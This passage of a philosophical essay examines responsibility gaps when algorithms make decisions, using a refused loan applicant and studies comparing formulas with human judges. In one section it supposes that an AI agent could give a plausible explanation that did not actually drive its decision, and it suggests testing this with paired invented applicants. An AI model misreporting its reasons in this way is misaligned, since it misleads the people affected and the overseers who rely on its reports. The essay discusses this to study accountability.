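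Sparrow's side can answer that a subordinate is a person. When a soldier disobeys a lawful order and shoots a prisoner, the soldier is to blame, and the commander may have a good excuse. A machine cannot share the blame, so the commander may have to take all of it. Danaher recalls the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the Allies executed for atrocities his troops committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and Yamashita was allegedly unaware of the crimes. If a strict rule of command responsibility can condemn someone in his position, it can also condemn people for machines they did not control. A looser rule might again leave nobody to blame.

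The head of lending is in a much better position than Yamashita was. The enemy had cut Yamashita's communications, but the head of lending can find out what the scoring system does before it scores any customers. So if a general is responsible for what his troops do, the case for holding the head of lending responsible for what the system does is even stronger.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

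Trystan Goetze, who wrote the essay on automated loans for the Blog of the APA, compares the people who build or deploy software to parents. Parents sometimes apologise for what their children have done and repair the damage, even though nobody thinks the parents did anything wrong. It is often unclear how far a child's behaviour is the parents' own doing, and Goetze calls this kind of tie moral entanglement. On this view, people who build or deploy a system are entangled with it through their work, so they should explain its decisions, apologise for its mistakes and fix them. If nobody can explain how the system decides, they should replace it.

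Goetze's proposal doesn't identify anyone who deserves blame, so it doesn't close Matthias's gap. It may also be hard to apply to a large firm. A child has one or two parents, but if hundreds of people worked on a system, each may expect somebody else to apologise.

Still, the proposal would give Daniel most of what he wants. He is after a loan and an explanation, and the bank could provide both without settling whether the head of lending is blameworthy.

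### Denying that the gap exists or matters

The philosopher Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022) summarises his argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If responsibility for a machine's action traces back to a person, there is no gap. If it doesn't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then nobody deserved blame and it was a mistake to demand a culprit. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) similarly conclude in *The risks of autonomous machines* that the harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They would instead ask whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

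The best answer draws on Himmelreich's definition of a gap, which Munch and colleagues quote. A gap occurs when something that can act but cannot be responsible does something for which nobody else is fully responsible, but a normal human who did the same thing would have been. Unlike a landslide that destroys a house, Schmidt's hiring system fits this definition, because a recruiter who turned the woman down out of prejudice would have been to blame. Tigard may be right that no culprit has escaped, but by replacing recruiters, the company has removed the person against whom the woman would have had a complaint.

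Whether that loss matters is a separate question. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, allows that gaps may occur and challenges pessimists to explain why they would be bad. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. Their disagreement is mostly about words, because even if Champagne is right about what "gap" means, Königs can call the same situation an absence of blame and repeat his challenge.

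Sparrow has a better reply to Königs, at least for war, because his reason does not depend on the word. If nobody can answer for a killing, the dead soldier's relatives cannot learn who made the decision or why. But this is a demand for answerability more than for blame, and an officer could satisfy much of it by explaining why he launched the weapon.

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace the disagreement to an older one about the "reactive attitudes", feelings such as resentment and gratitude that people direct at one another. Philosophers who think responsibility depends largely on these attitudes will be troubled when resentment has no proper target. Those who think it depends only on what somebody deserves will see the same case as an accident, and more facts about machines would not settle the dispute between the two groups.

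### Gaps that might be welcome

In his 2022 paper, Danaher went further than Königs and argued that some gaps are good. He was thinking of tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and a person does some wrong whatever they choose. Doctors faced such choices early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they had to decide which patients got ventilators. A person can pretend that the choice isn't tragic, delegate it, or make it and live with the guilt. Delegating it to another human only passes on the guilt. A machine feels none, so delegating to it could spare everyone, provided people accept that nobody is responsible for the result. Danaher would allow this only for tragic choices and only with reliable systems.

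The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, whose view Danaher discusses, holds that delegation cannot remove responsibility, so hospital managers who let software divide a budget among treatments are as responsible for the division as if they had made it themselves. Danaher answers that it can be right to hand over a choice even when the choice has no right answer, as when people in a dispute agree to use an arbitrator. He adds that nobody should take the blame for a tragic choice.

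Arbitrators, however, can give reasons for their rulings. And if nobody deserves blame for a tragic choice, the doctor who makes it doesn't either. Delegating the choice to a machine would then spare the doctor a painful feeling, which is worth something, but it would not create a new responsibility gap. Danaher also recognises that officials could call an ordinary decision tragic to hide their own responsibility for it, and he wants open deliberation before anyone delegates. Daniel's bank would fail that test, since it could have added a field for illness.

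Munch and colleagues defend some responsibility gaps even where no choice is tragic. They imagine a government that must process applications for financial aid, using either officials or an AI system that makes the same number and kinds of mistakes. If it uses officials, some will be responsible for wrongly refusing people. Being responsible is bad for the officials, who may face punishment or guilt, and Munch and colleagues think it is bad for them even if nobody ever finds out. They ask the reader to imagine being the parent of Anna, who has died in a fight with Dora in which one woman attacked and the other only defended herself. The parent would hope that Anna was not the attacker, even if no one else could ever learn the truth. The government therefore has one reason to prefer the AI system, though other reasons may outweigh it.

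Officials would also lose the credit for decisions they got right. Munch and colleagues consider this objection and offer a calculation. Suppose that being responsible for a correct decision is worth +10 to an official and being responsible for a wrong one is worth −10. An official who is right four times in ten then averages

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2

per decision, while software, which cannot be responsible, scores 0. But an official who is right nine times in ten averages +8, which is a reason to keep that official. For the sum to favour software at that level of accuracy, a wrong decision would have to count more than nine times as heavily as a right one. Munch and colleagues do think that wrongs often weigh more, though they give no figure.

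A more basic difficulty is that the government in Munch and colleagues' example knows mistakes will happen. If it adopts the software so that nobody will be responsible for them, responsibility can be traced back to the government. Munch and colleagues set aside the question of whether anyone can create a responsibility gap on purpose, but their practical advice depends on the answer. The gap also benefits the officials, while a family that wrongly loses its aid has one fewer person to hold to account.

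### A formula whose results anyone can work out

This helps Daniel's bank only if the gap argument applies to its scoring system. Matthias did not mean the argument to cover every computer. He says that when programmers write out each instruction themselves, the errors are always theirs. He also sees little difficulty with "expert systems", which store their knowledge as explicit rules, because people can inspect and correct the rules. Danaher similarly thinks it may be easy to assign blame for a simple rule-following robot with a handful of creators.

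The bank's system belongs with these cases. Its developers estimated the weights from the records of past borrowers, so the formula is in a sense learned. But they fixed the weights before the bank began to use it, and the same file always gets the same score. The engineers could have entered an invented applicant with three missed payments, read off the score, and seen that a stay in hospital would not change it. The head of lending could have run the same test in an afternoon, so Matthias's argument excuses neither him nor the engineers.

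An omitted variable is easier to foresee than most faults, even in a system that learns. A neural network, which stores what it has learned as many adjustable weights, may combine 200 facts about a borrower in ways its makers cannot follow, but they can still check whether illness is one of those facts. Some of the other facts may be rough signs of illness, but they do not include the doctor's letter.

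The case changes if the bank feeds the letter itself into the network. Matthias points out that nobody can look inside such a system to see what information is absent. The network might receive the letter and give the illness no weight, without anyone at the bank realising. His argument is therefore stronger for systems that take in almost everything than for the ones that critics accuse of leaving things out.

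### Many hands

A predictable formula might still leave nobody to blame if enough people contributed to it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it is the first of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that bureaucracies and companies can create culpability gaps in this way even without machine learning. AI increases the number of people and organizations involved. For one automated car, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count a driver, a manufacturer, two software companies, other drivers who supply data, a standards agency, a traffic regulator and a licensing body.

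When many people are involved, the guilty can be hard to find. AI Futures gives the example of a wrongful conviction. The police may have mishandled the investigation, the prosecutor may have misled the court and the judge may have been biased. It could take years to establish who did what, but that doesn't mean nobody did wrong.

Blame also doesn't disappear just because many people were involved. If ten people at the bank could each have asked about illness and none did, all ten are at fault. Danaher argues that in a large team, where no individual controls the final product, each member may deserve only a little blame. This is plausible for punishment, which should be proportionate to what a person did, but less plausible for answerability, since every member can still explain their own part.

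A real gap in responsibility is more likely when knowledge is divided. Suppose the engineers know that their system ignores illness but assume that loan officers will correct for it, while the head of lending knows that his officers cannot override the score but assumes that it already allows for illness. A single email would have corrected both assumptions, so their ignorance looks like their own fault. They would have a sound excuse only if each had asked and received a believable but false answer from someone who had made an honest mistake. That can happen, but only where people took a good deal of care. An organisation that asked no questions therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that knowledge was divided among many staff.

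Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and divides it into two new concepts. The epistemic responsibility gap concerns knowledge, and control misalignment concerns control that is not where it should be. Daniel's bank seems to have a control misalignment, because Ruth sees the doctor's letter but cannot act on it, while the head of lending could act on it but never sees it. An appeals desk would correct this, whether or not anybody deserves blame for it.

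## The view that the machine itself can be responsible

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers agree that no current computer can be morally responsible. If they are right, the machine can't be to blame for what happened to Daniel, even if nobody at the bank is either. A few philosophers have tried to describe what a computer would need to be responsible. Daniel Dennett suggested in 1997 that it could be if it were able to reflect on its own beliefs and desires, as HAL 9000 seems to do in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two later proposals go further. Under one, a moral agent needs much less than philosophers usually require, while under the other, most of the usual requirements remain but software could meet them.

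### Moral agents that deserve no blame

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, separate being a source of good or evil from deserving praise or blame for it. They compare software to dogs. A search-and-rescue dog does good when it finds a missing person, but dogs can also do damage. Owners reward and correct their dogs without thinking the dogs deserve blame. Floridi and Sanders call anything that can act for good or evil a moral agent, even if it has no free will or mind.

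On their account, an agent must respond to its surroundings, be able to change its state without an outside prompt, and be able to change the rules by which it does so. Whether something counts as an agent depends on which of its features an observer takes into account. Their example is Menace, a set of matchboxes and coloured beads that the researcher Donald Michie used to show how a machine could learn noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position in the game and each bead for a possible move. The operator chooses a move by drawing a bead at random, and removes beads after a loss or adds them after a win. Someone who watches only the games sees a player whose strategy improves, but an observer who can also see the boxes finds a fixed rule for moving beads, so for that observer Menace is not an agent.

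This makes it hard to decide whom to blame, because a learning system could be a moral agent for Daniel, who sees only its decisions, and a mere mechanism for the engineers who can read the code. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, gives priority to the engineers' view in at least one kind of case. It argues that if the table of rules controlling a system cannot change, the system is not a moral agent and its designer bears full responsibility. The bank's formula is fixed in this way. It would also fail Floridi and Sanders's own test, since it does nothing until Ruth types in an application.

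Floridi and Sanders want a way to deal with harmful software when nobody can work out which person was at fault. People can modify or delete the software, much as an owner corrects a dog, and in this sense Floridi and Sanders call it "accountable". This is much weaker than answerability, because nobody expects the software, or the dog, to explain itself. The philosopher Deborah Johnson objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, that treating software as an independent moral agent draws attention away from the people who make and use it, without whom it would do nothing. Floridi and Sanders don't say that those people are innocent, and somebody still has to decide that the software needs correcting and then correct it. At Daniel's bank, that would be the head of lending and the engineers. Floridi and Sanders' proposal makes it possible to call the refusal an evil that the system caused,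 but it doesn't take blame away from anyone.

### The comparison with companies

The philosopher Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defends a more ambitious view, that software can be an agent of the same general kind as a company, with electronic parts in place of people. He starts from organisations such as the company that ran the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet the courts found nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Many theorists of group agency would say that the company itself was responsible, over and above its staff. Economists already explain what firms do by ascribing goals and beliefs to them, and List thinks that if such explanations are indispensable, there is reason to believe that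 firms really are agents.

List doesn't argue that a machine must be responsible because blame would otherwise go missing. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which no human is to blame, and the hurricane isn't to blame either. He sets three conditions for being fit to be held responsible:

1. Moral agency: the entity can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and can respond appropriately to those judgements.
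2. Knowledge: it has the information it needs to make them, or reasonable access to that information.
3. Control: it has the control it needs to choose between its options.

A well-run company can meet all of these conditions. It may have an ethics committee and a compliance department, and outsiders can challenge its actions and be given reasons. List calls such organisations "conversable", a term he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit.

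### Three systems at Daniel's bank

The bank's formula meets none of List's conditions. Nothing in it represents a refusal as right or wrong. It has no information about Daniel's illness and no way to ask about it. The file fixes the score, so the formula has no options to choose between.

Suppose the bank replaces the formula with a neural network that takes in 200 facts about each borrower and keeps adjusting its weights as people repay or default. The network may use more information about Daniel, and its makers may be unable to predict its scores. But a system can be unpredictable without choosing anything, as the weather is. The network still only estimates the chance of default and can't consider whether refusing a man who was ill would be fair. So even if the learning machines that Matthias had in mind create a responsibility gap, they can't bear the missing responsibility themselves.

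An AI agent of the kind available in 2026 is a harder case, because it can plan and carry out a series of steps and explain what it is doing. Suppose it reads the doctor's letter, emails Daniel to ask when he went back to work, checks the bank's lending policy and recommends refusing the loan. It explains that illness excuses the missed payments but that the policy requires six months of steady income. Daniel writes back that this rule punishes people for having been in hospital, and the agent changes its recommendation.

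The agent plainly has the knowledge. It also has some control, since it could have recommended the loan at the start or passed the case to Ruth, though only within the permissions the bank gave it. People will disagree about whether it has moral agency. List holds that if observers can make sense of something as an agent, that is good evidence, but not proof, that it is one. The agent's explanation is evidence of this sort, and it could be misleading, because software can produce a plausible reason that had no effect on the result. The bank could test the explanation by submitting pairs of invented applicants who differ only in why they missed their payments. If the agent's explanation is that it excuses illness, but it treats sick and careless applicants alike, the explanation is false. If it passes many such tests, it responds to the considerations it cites, which is a large part of what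 List's first condition requires. In 2021 List thought that AI systems were still far from moral agency, but he regarded the question as empirical, and a 2026 agent comes much closer than the systems he was describing.

### Does it understand the reason?

The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks that no amount of such testing would be enough. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines creatures that behave exactly as people do but feel nothing, and argues that they could not be moral agents. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

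1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for a moral reason, one has to care about it and understand why it matters.
3. Nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without having felt pain.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. Algorithms are therefore not moral agents.

One of her examples is a robot that offers to carry a stranger's heavy shopping. The stranger's aching arms would give a person a reason to help. The robot does not know what aching arms feel like, so she says the ache is only part of an instruction for the robot.

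Véliz also wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only programme it. That no longer describes how AI agents behave, since anyone can type an argument to one and see its recommendation change. Her deeper claim doesn't depend on it, though, because she could say that Daniel's complaint altered the agent's output without mattering to the agent at all.

Her evidence that understanding depends on feeling comes partly from psychopaths, some of whom are highly intelligent and can discuss moral arguments but feel no guilt or sympathy. If they can't appreciate morality, then intelligence is not enough. But psychopaths are sentient, since they feel pain and pleasure. Their case therefore shows at most that humans need some emotional capacity to grasp moral reasons, not that a being with no feelings could never do so.

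Defenders of List's view can point out that the ferry company felt nothing when the ship sank. They can argue that if a company can be responsible without feelings of its own, software should not need them either. List thinks consciousness is necessary for having moral rights in one's own name but not for being responsible. A critic will answer that the company's directors could feel horror at what had happened, and that the company understood the wrong through them. List replies that responsibility depends on whether the organisation as a whole responds to reasons, however it does so.

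That reply works for companies but is less convincing for software, because every company that anyone has blamed had people in it who could feel pain. Companies show that a responsible entity needn't have feelings of its own, but they leave open whether an entity with no feeling anywhere inside it could be responsible. List points out that people make up a company, whereas they usually only build an AI system and start it.

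Another objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, is that a machine's choices aren't its own because engineers gave it all its capacities. This objection is weaker, because adults' choices are their own even though nobody chooses their genes or upbringing. List, like Sparrow, compares a machine's makers to the parents of grown-up children.

### Punishing it, and hearing it apologise

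Sparrow ruled out blaming weapons because they cannot suffer. Véliz agrees that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", since only a being that values freedom can lose anything by it. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* extends the point to praise and censure, which it considers rational only towards beings that can feel something like pride or shame.

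A company can't be locked up either, but a court can fine it and a regulator can withdraw its licence. These penalties work because shareholders lose money and managers fear for their jobs. A fine on the bank's AI agent would have no such effect. Even if the agent had its own account, losing money would change its behaviour only if engineers had designed it to respond to the balance. Retraining the agent might work very well, but that is repair rather than punishment, like taking beads out of Menace's boxes. Repair may satisfy people who value punishment only because it prevents harm, but it will not satisfy those who felt Danaher's retribution gap, because they think wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

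Victims may also want to confront a wrongdoer for reasons that have little to do with punishment. In a competition essay, *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) argues that it can help a victim to look the wrongdoer in the eye and say "you have wronged me". She thinks saying this to a computer is almost as absurd as accusing a heart attack of violating someone's right to life.

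Part of apologising is committing to put things right. An AI agent could write Daniel a graceful apology, but it can neither lend him money nor change the policy unless the bank lets it. If the bank gives it that authority, the agent is speaking for the bank, as a press officer might, and the apology is the bank's. A company can owe an apology because it can pay to repair the damage and promise to change its future conduct. At present the agent can do neither independently of its owner.

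### If the machine carries blame, does the bank carry less?

Even if all these objections fail and the agent deserves blame for refusing Daniel, it doesn't follow that the head of lending deserves less. A harm doesn't generally come with a fixed amount of blame to share out. When one man pays another to burn down a shop, the arsonist's guilt doesn't halve his client's. Each man's blame depends on what he himself knew and controlled.

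Imagine two banks whose heads of lending have the same powers and the same information about their software. One bank's agent can deserve blame and the other's can't, but both turn Daniel down for the same bad reason. It is hard to see why the first head of lending should be less to blame than the second.

Delegation sometimes excuses people. A hospital manager who hires a well-qualified surgeon is usually not to blame when the surgeon makes a careless mistake, because the manager had good grounds for trusting the surgeon. Someone who relies on a thoroughly tested machine would have the same excuse, even if the machine were not a moral agent.

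List's comparison with parents does not help the bank. Parents stop being responsible for their children as the children grow up, but they also lose their authority over them. The bank can still restrict its agent or switch it off, which makes it more like an employer than the parent of an adult.

On List's theory, a responsible machine would be to blame in addition to people, not in place of them. He holds people responsible for what an AI system does to the extent that they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. He sometimes writes as if a harm called for a certain total of responsibility, and people might bear too little to reach it. Even then, the machine would make up the shortfall after people had taken their share.

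Observers may not reason this carefully, and their tendency to blame machines could protect the bank whether or not it deserves protection. This is Véliz's main practical worry. She argues that if people blame software, which cannot be responsible, those who design and commission it will have less reason to be careful.

### Electronic persons

Compensation, unlike blame, is often a fixed sum. If a court decided that the refusal had cost Daniel £5,000, he could collect it only once, so it would matter a good deal whom the law allowed him to sue.

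In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended that the European Commission explore giving the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. List reports that supporters said this would let robots carry their own insurance and would put them on a par with companies, which are already legal persons, without giving them human rights. The roboticist Noel Sharkey accused manufacturers of seeking personhood for their machines to escape responsibility for what the machines did.

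List answers that making companies legal persons has not absolved their directors. Directors do remain liable for their own wrongdoing, but company law also protects shareholders, who normally lose no more than they invested when a company can't pay its debts. If the law treated the AI agent as a company and the bank as its shareholder, Daniel could win his case and collect nothing because the agent had no money. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to require the agent to hold assets or insurance, as List suggests, or keep the bank liable alongside it.

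List would grant legal personhood to AI systems only if doing so served people, or other beings that matter in their own right, and he suspects it doesn't while the systems' autonomy is limited. He would also forbid autonomous systems in high-stakes settings unless they were fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives took full responsibility for them. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his paper, considers the demand for "moral" AI too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality.

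According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks people may well be able to build machines with the capacities of moral agents, but she sees no coherent reason to do it, because both the machines and the rules about who counts as responsible are human creations that a society can arrange as it likes. For systems that aren't responsible agents, List suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm the system does even if nobody was at fault. Daniel could then claim against the bank for any harm the law recognised, and the court would not need to decide whether the system that turned him down was a responsible agent.

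## The case for scores that leave things out

Critics treat the missing field for illness as a fault in the bank's system. Defenders of scoring reply that leaving facts out can be the purpose of such a system, and that a written formula makes the people behind it easier to hold responsible. Their argument runs:

1. Some of what officials used to consider was favouritism, prejudice or noise, meaning variation that has nothing to do with the case.
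2. An official who weighs a case privately mixes good reasons with bad ones, and often nobody can separate them afterwards, including the official.
3. A score takes in only the facts on a list, so it shuts out everything else.
4. The list exists in writing, so anyone who can see it can test it and object to it.
5. The people who chose the list are therefore easier to hold to account than officials who decided case by case.

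The claims about how well people decide are separate from the claims about accountability, because a formula could predict defaults better than any loan officer and still be secret.

Bail courts keep good records of how officials use their discretion. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates heard from a prosecutor and a public defender, then decided whether to release the defendant on a personal bond, which requires no cash up front. In similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

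Manchanda and colleagues also found that short rules, using facts such as age and pending cases, could reproduce at least 85% of the rulings of 17 magistrates. Guessing "refused" every time would do nearly as well, because the magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases. The 85% figure also excludes rulings that no good rule could explain. Still, the result suggests that officials who are free to consider everything may rely on only a few facts. If Ruth's colleagues worked this way, each loan officer at the bank followed a different, unwritten lending policy.

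### Meehl and the broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts with formulas in a 1954 book. He used "clinical prediction" to mean whatever an expert does informally in their head, and "statistical prediction" to mean a fixed rule based on how often things happened in the past. Meehl limited the comparison to questions with a few possible answers and gave both sides the same information, as Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*.

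The earliest study Meehl found dates from the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess rated Illinois prisoners on 21 factors, such as age and whether they had held a job, gave one point for each favourable factor and added up the points. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, only one committed another crime. Of the 25 with fewer than five points, 19 did. Burgess also compared his method with the judgments of two prison psychiatrists. His method was right about 86% of the men it marked as likely to succeed on parole and 51% of those it marked as likely to fail. The first psychiatrist was right about 85% and 30%, and the second about 80% and 51%, although both, unlike the formula, could answer "uncertain" in hard cases.

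Later research mostly supported this. Recht cites a review from 2000 that covered 136 predictions. Formulas were clearly more accurate than the experts in 46% of them, about as accurate in 48%, and clearly less accurate in fewer than 6%.

Meehl knew that a formula can miss something obvious. Suppose Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance of his going near zero, and will be right to ignore the 90% figure. Daniel could say that his stay in hospital is a similar reason to set a formula aside.

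But a broken leg is an unusually good reason for an exception, because nobody doubts that it will keep someone from going to the cinema. Daniel's doctor can confirm that he was ill, but it is unclear how much this lowers his chance of default. Meehl proposed recording experts' guesses in such cases and counting how often they were right. He wrote that "we would be well advised to ignore" an expert who did worse than the table even when he felt sure that a case was different.

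The bank could check whether its formula leaves out a useful fact, but only if it allows some exceptions. Suppose 100 applicants have scores that imply a 33% chance of default, and Ruth lends to them anyway because illness explains their missed payments. If only 12 of them default, she has probably found a fact that belongs in the formula, but if 35 do, she probably hasn't.

Recht thinks that Meehl rigged the contest by judging everyone on averages. Put borrowers with identical files into one group, and let *q* be the share of the group that defaults. Each forecast *p* earns a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. The average penalty for the group is then

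*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. So the best forecast for anyone in the group is the group's own default rate. A formula with enough past cases will come close to that rate, as long as future borrowers resemble past ones. An officer who sees only the file can at best match it.

The derivation explains why formulas so often outperform people, but it assumes that the officer and the formula have the same facts. Ruth also has a doctor's letter that distinguishes Daniel from other people with identical files. So Meehl's evidence supports using a formula to combine the facts in the file, but it doesn't settle what Ruth should do with the letter.

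### Sums that beat experts

In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that formulas with crude weights often work just as well as those with carefully chosen ones. He looked at how professors at the University of Oregon rated their graduate students a few years after admission. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with these later ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula with statistically fitted weights for test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38. A formula that put the same three measures on a common scale and weighted them equally reached 0.48.

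The committee's figure is shaky because it covers only 23 of the 111 students. But equal weights also beat the average human judge in the four other studies Dawes tabulated.

Another of his examples is close to Ruth's job. Researchers asked 43 loan officers to look at the finances of 60 firms and pick out the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly on average. The ratio of assets to liabilities classified 80% correctly by itself, and only nine officers did better.

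Dawes attributes this to people being good at choosing which facts matter but bad at combining them. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors recorded features of each biopsy and then rated the disease's overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did. The exact weight given to each fact matters little, provided that each counts in the right direction, because different weightings tend to produce similar rankings.

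On this account, human judgment is most needed in choosing what goes into a score, so the head of lending can't blame that choice on the mathematics. Lacking the data to weight illness precisely isn't much of an excuse either. If the bank had good reason to think that missed payments mean less when the borrower was in hospital, it could have started with a rough weight.

### When judges overrule the score

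Meehl and Dawes mostly compared people and formulas that had the same facts. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied people who had more facts than the formula. They used 37,855 bail cases that came before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. For each case, the judge received a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also contained facts that the algorithm ignored, such as the defendant's address and signs of mental illness. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. The judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases.

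It is hard to tell whether those overrides helped, because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. A strict judge may also see little misconduct simply because she releases few people. Angelova and colleagues deal with both problems in these steps:

1. Take the share of defendants that a judge releases, say 80%, and the misconduct rate *M* among them.
2. Imagine that the algorithm releases the same share, starting with the lowest risk scores, and call the misconduct rate in this group *A*.
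3. Estimate *A*, even though the judge detained some of the people in the group. The court assigned cases almost at random, so the judges saw similar defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Plot each judge's misconduct rate against the share of low-scoring defendants that the judge released, and extend the line to 100%.
4. Subtract *A* from *M*. If the result is above zero, the judge's departures from the algorithm made the decisions less accurate.

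On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of people. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than random release would have. The standard errors are 6 and 14 points, so the second figure is much less certain. The results also depend on extending the line correctly, but with a method that relied less on this, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

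The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. Because the estimates for individual judges are noisy, Angelova and colleagues compared a group of judges who probably belonged to this minority with the others. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and treated the facts in its formula similarly, but they differed in how they used other facts. The weaker judges were more inclined to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were less inclined to detain people whom court staff had flagged as a threat, which does predict it. After police arrested an unrelated defendant for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

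The better judges set cash bail less often and used supervision and drug treatment more. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to mental health, addiction and financial resources, and less to race. Experience made no clear difference, but former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

These results support the claim that discretion often adds noise. They give less support to leaving facts out permanently, because the better judges seem to have used facts that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues suggest adding such facts to it. Bail also suits a formula unusually well because the law sets a single goal that researchers can measure. A judge passing sentence has several goals, and a formula that serves only one of them may still look accurate.

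### Questioning a formula

Paired applications could check an AI agent's explanations, and they can also show whether a formula is harder on people from Daniel's part of town. Nobody could run that test on Ruth's old decisions. In *Algorithms as discrimination detectors*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) argue that algorithms have to be specified in far more detail than human decisions usually can be, which can make discrimination easier to find.

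Someone has to check the results, because removing a prejudiced official doesn't guarantee that they are fair. Discretion can let prejudice in. Judges in Kentucky were more likely to override low-risk scores for Black defendants, according to *Discretion in the Loop* (2025). But in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) would also count a process as discriminatory if it favours one group over similarly qualified people in another, even if it never considers group membership.

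*Beyond Explanation* (2026) adds that formulas are easier to test because a tester can change one fact at a time. If an applicant scores 0.73 and needs 0.80, the tester can see exactly which changes would have been enough. The same formula also decides thousands of cases, so a fault in one may reveal a fault in all of them. But a lawyer can't cross-examine a formula as they could Ruth, so without access for testing, Daniel may learn less from a score than he would have by questioning an official.

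A secret score therefore loses the advantage its defenders claim for it. As *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out, a job applicant who learns only that an opaque system rejected them has nothing to challenge. A Chicago Booth article on work by Kleinberg and his co-authors predicts that companies will resist disclosure because keeping the data is expensive and the details may help competitors. *Beyond Explanation* suggests addressing the second problem by letting people test how a system behaves without giving them its code.

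If the bank does disclose its formula, the defenders have a good answer to the charge of hiding. When loan officers made the decisions, Daniel could ask only why one of them had refused him. Now a single policy covers every applicant, and the formula, which has no field for illness, is written evidence of what the head of lending accepted when he bought the system.

### What else a person is owed

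A more accurate formula might not help Daniel. If people who have been in hospital default more often than others with similar files, an accurate formula would count his illness against him. Many people would think that unfair even if the statistics were right. The bank might leave illness out to protect people like him, even though this would make the formula somewhat less accurate.

Daniel may also want someone to listen to him. Dawes once overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her on mere numbers, without an interview, and ask how they could tell what she was like. Dawes answered that they couldn't, and that an interview wouldn't have helped. Her grades recorded years of work, and he thought it conceited to suppose that half an hour of talk would reveal more. He added that when a department makes an exception for one applicant's special talent, it turns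 away someone with a higher score whose talents nobody investigated. Daniel's letter raises the same problem, because other applicants may have been just as ill but not thought to bring a letter.

This is a good reply to a complaint about prediction, but the woman may have meant that anyone making an important decision about her should hear her first, whatever they decide. One reason for a hearing is that records are often wrong. In Harris County, between 2% and 33% of rulings fitted no good rule, depending on the magistrate. When Manchanda and colleagues read a sample of these rulings, every one involved an error in the records, charges from outside the county, or details the magistrate had mentioned that were missing from the data. They conclude that people always need some recourse to a human.

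If the bank is going to treat Daniel as a careless borrower, he has some claim to tell his side to a person who must reply, even if listening to him never corrects a decision or improves the bank's forecasts. That claim is stronger when the decision is about jail or welfare benefits than about a loan he could seek elsewhere. Recht makes the related point that an institution may care about averages, but the person affected cares more about their own case.

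Having a human decide does not guarantee that the defendant is heard, though. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, judges generally made up their minds from the report before the hearing, which took place by video, usually lasted less than five minutes, and typically included no questions to the defendant. Those defendants would have lost little chance to be heard if the algorithm had decided alone. Because the judges usually heard so little from defendants, the study also can't show what judges might learn by listening.

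### What the defence requires

The defence works only if someone with authority has considered the missing fact and is willing to explain why it should not count. Daniel's bank may not meet this condition, because its records may never have had a place to record illness. The head of lending could still find a reason now for leaving illness out, but he could not claim that it had been his reason all along.

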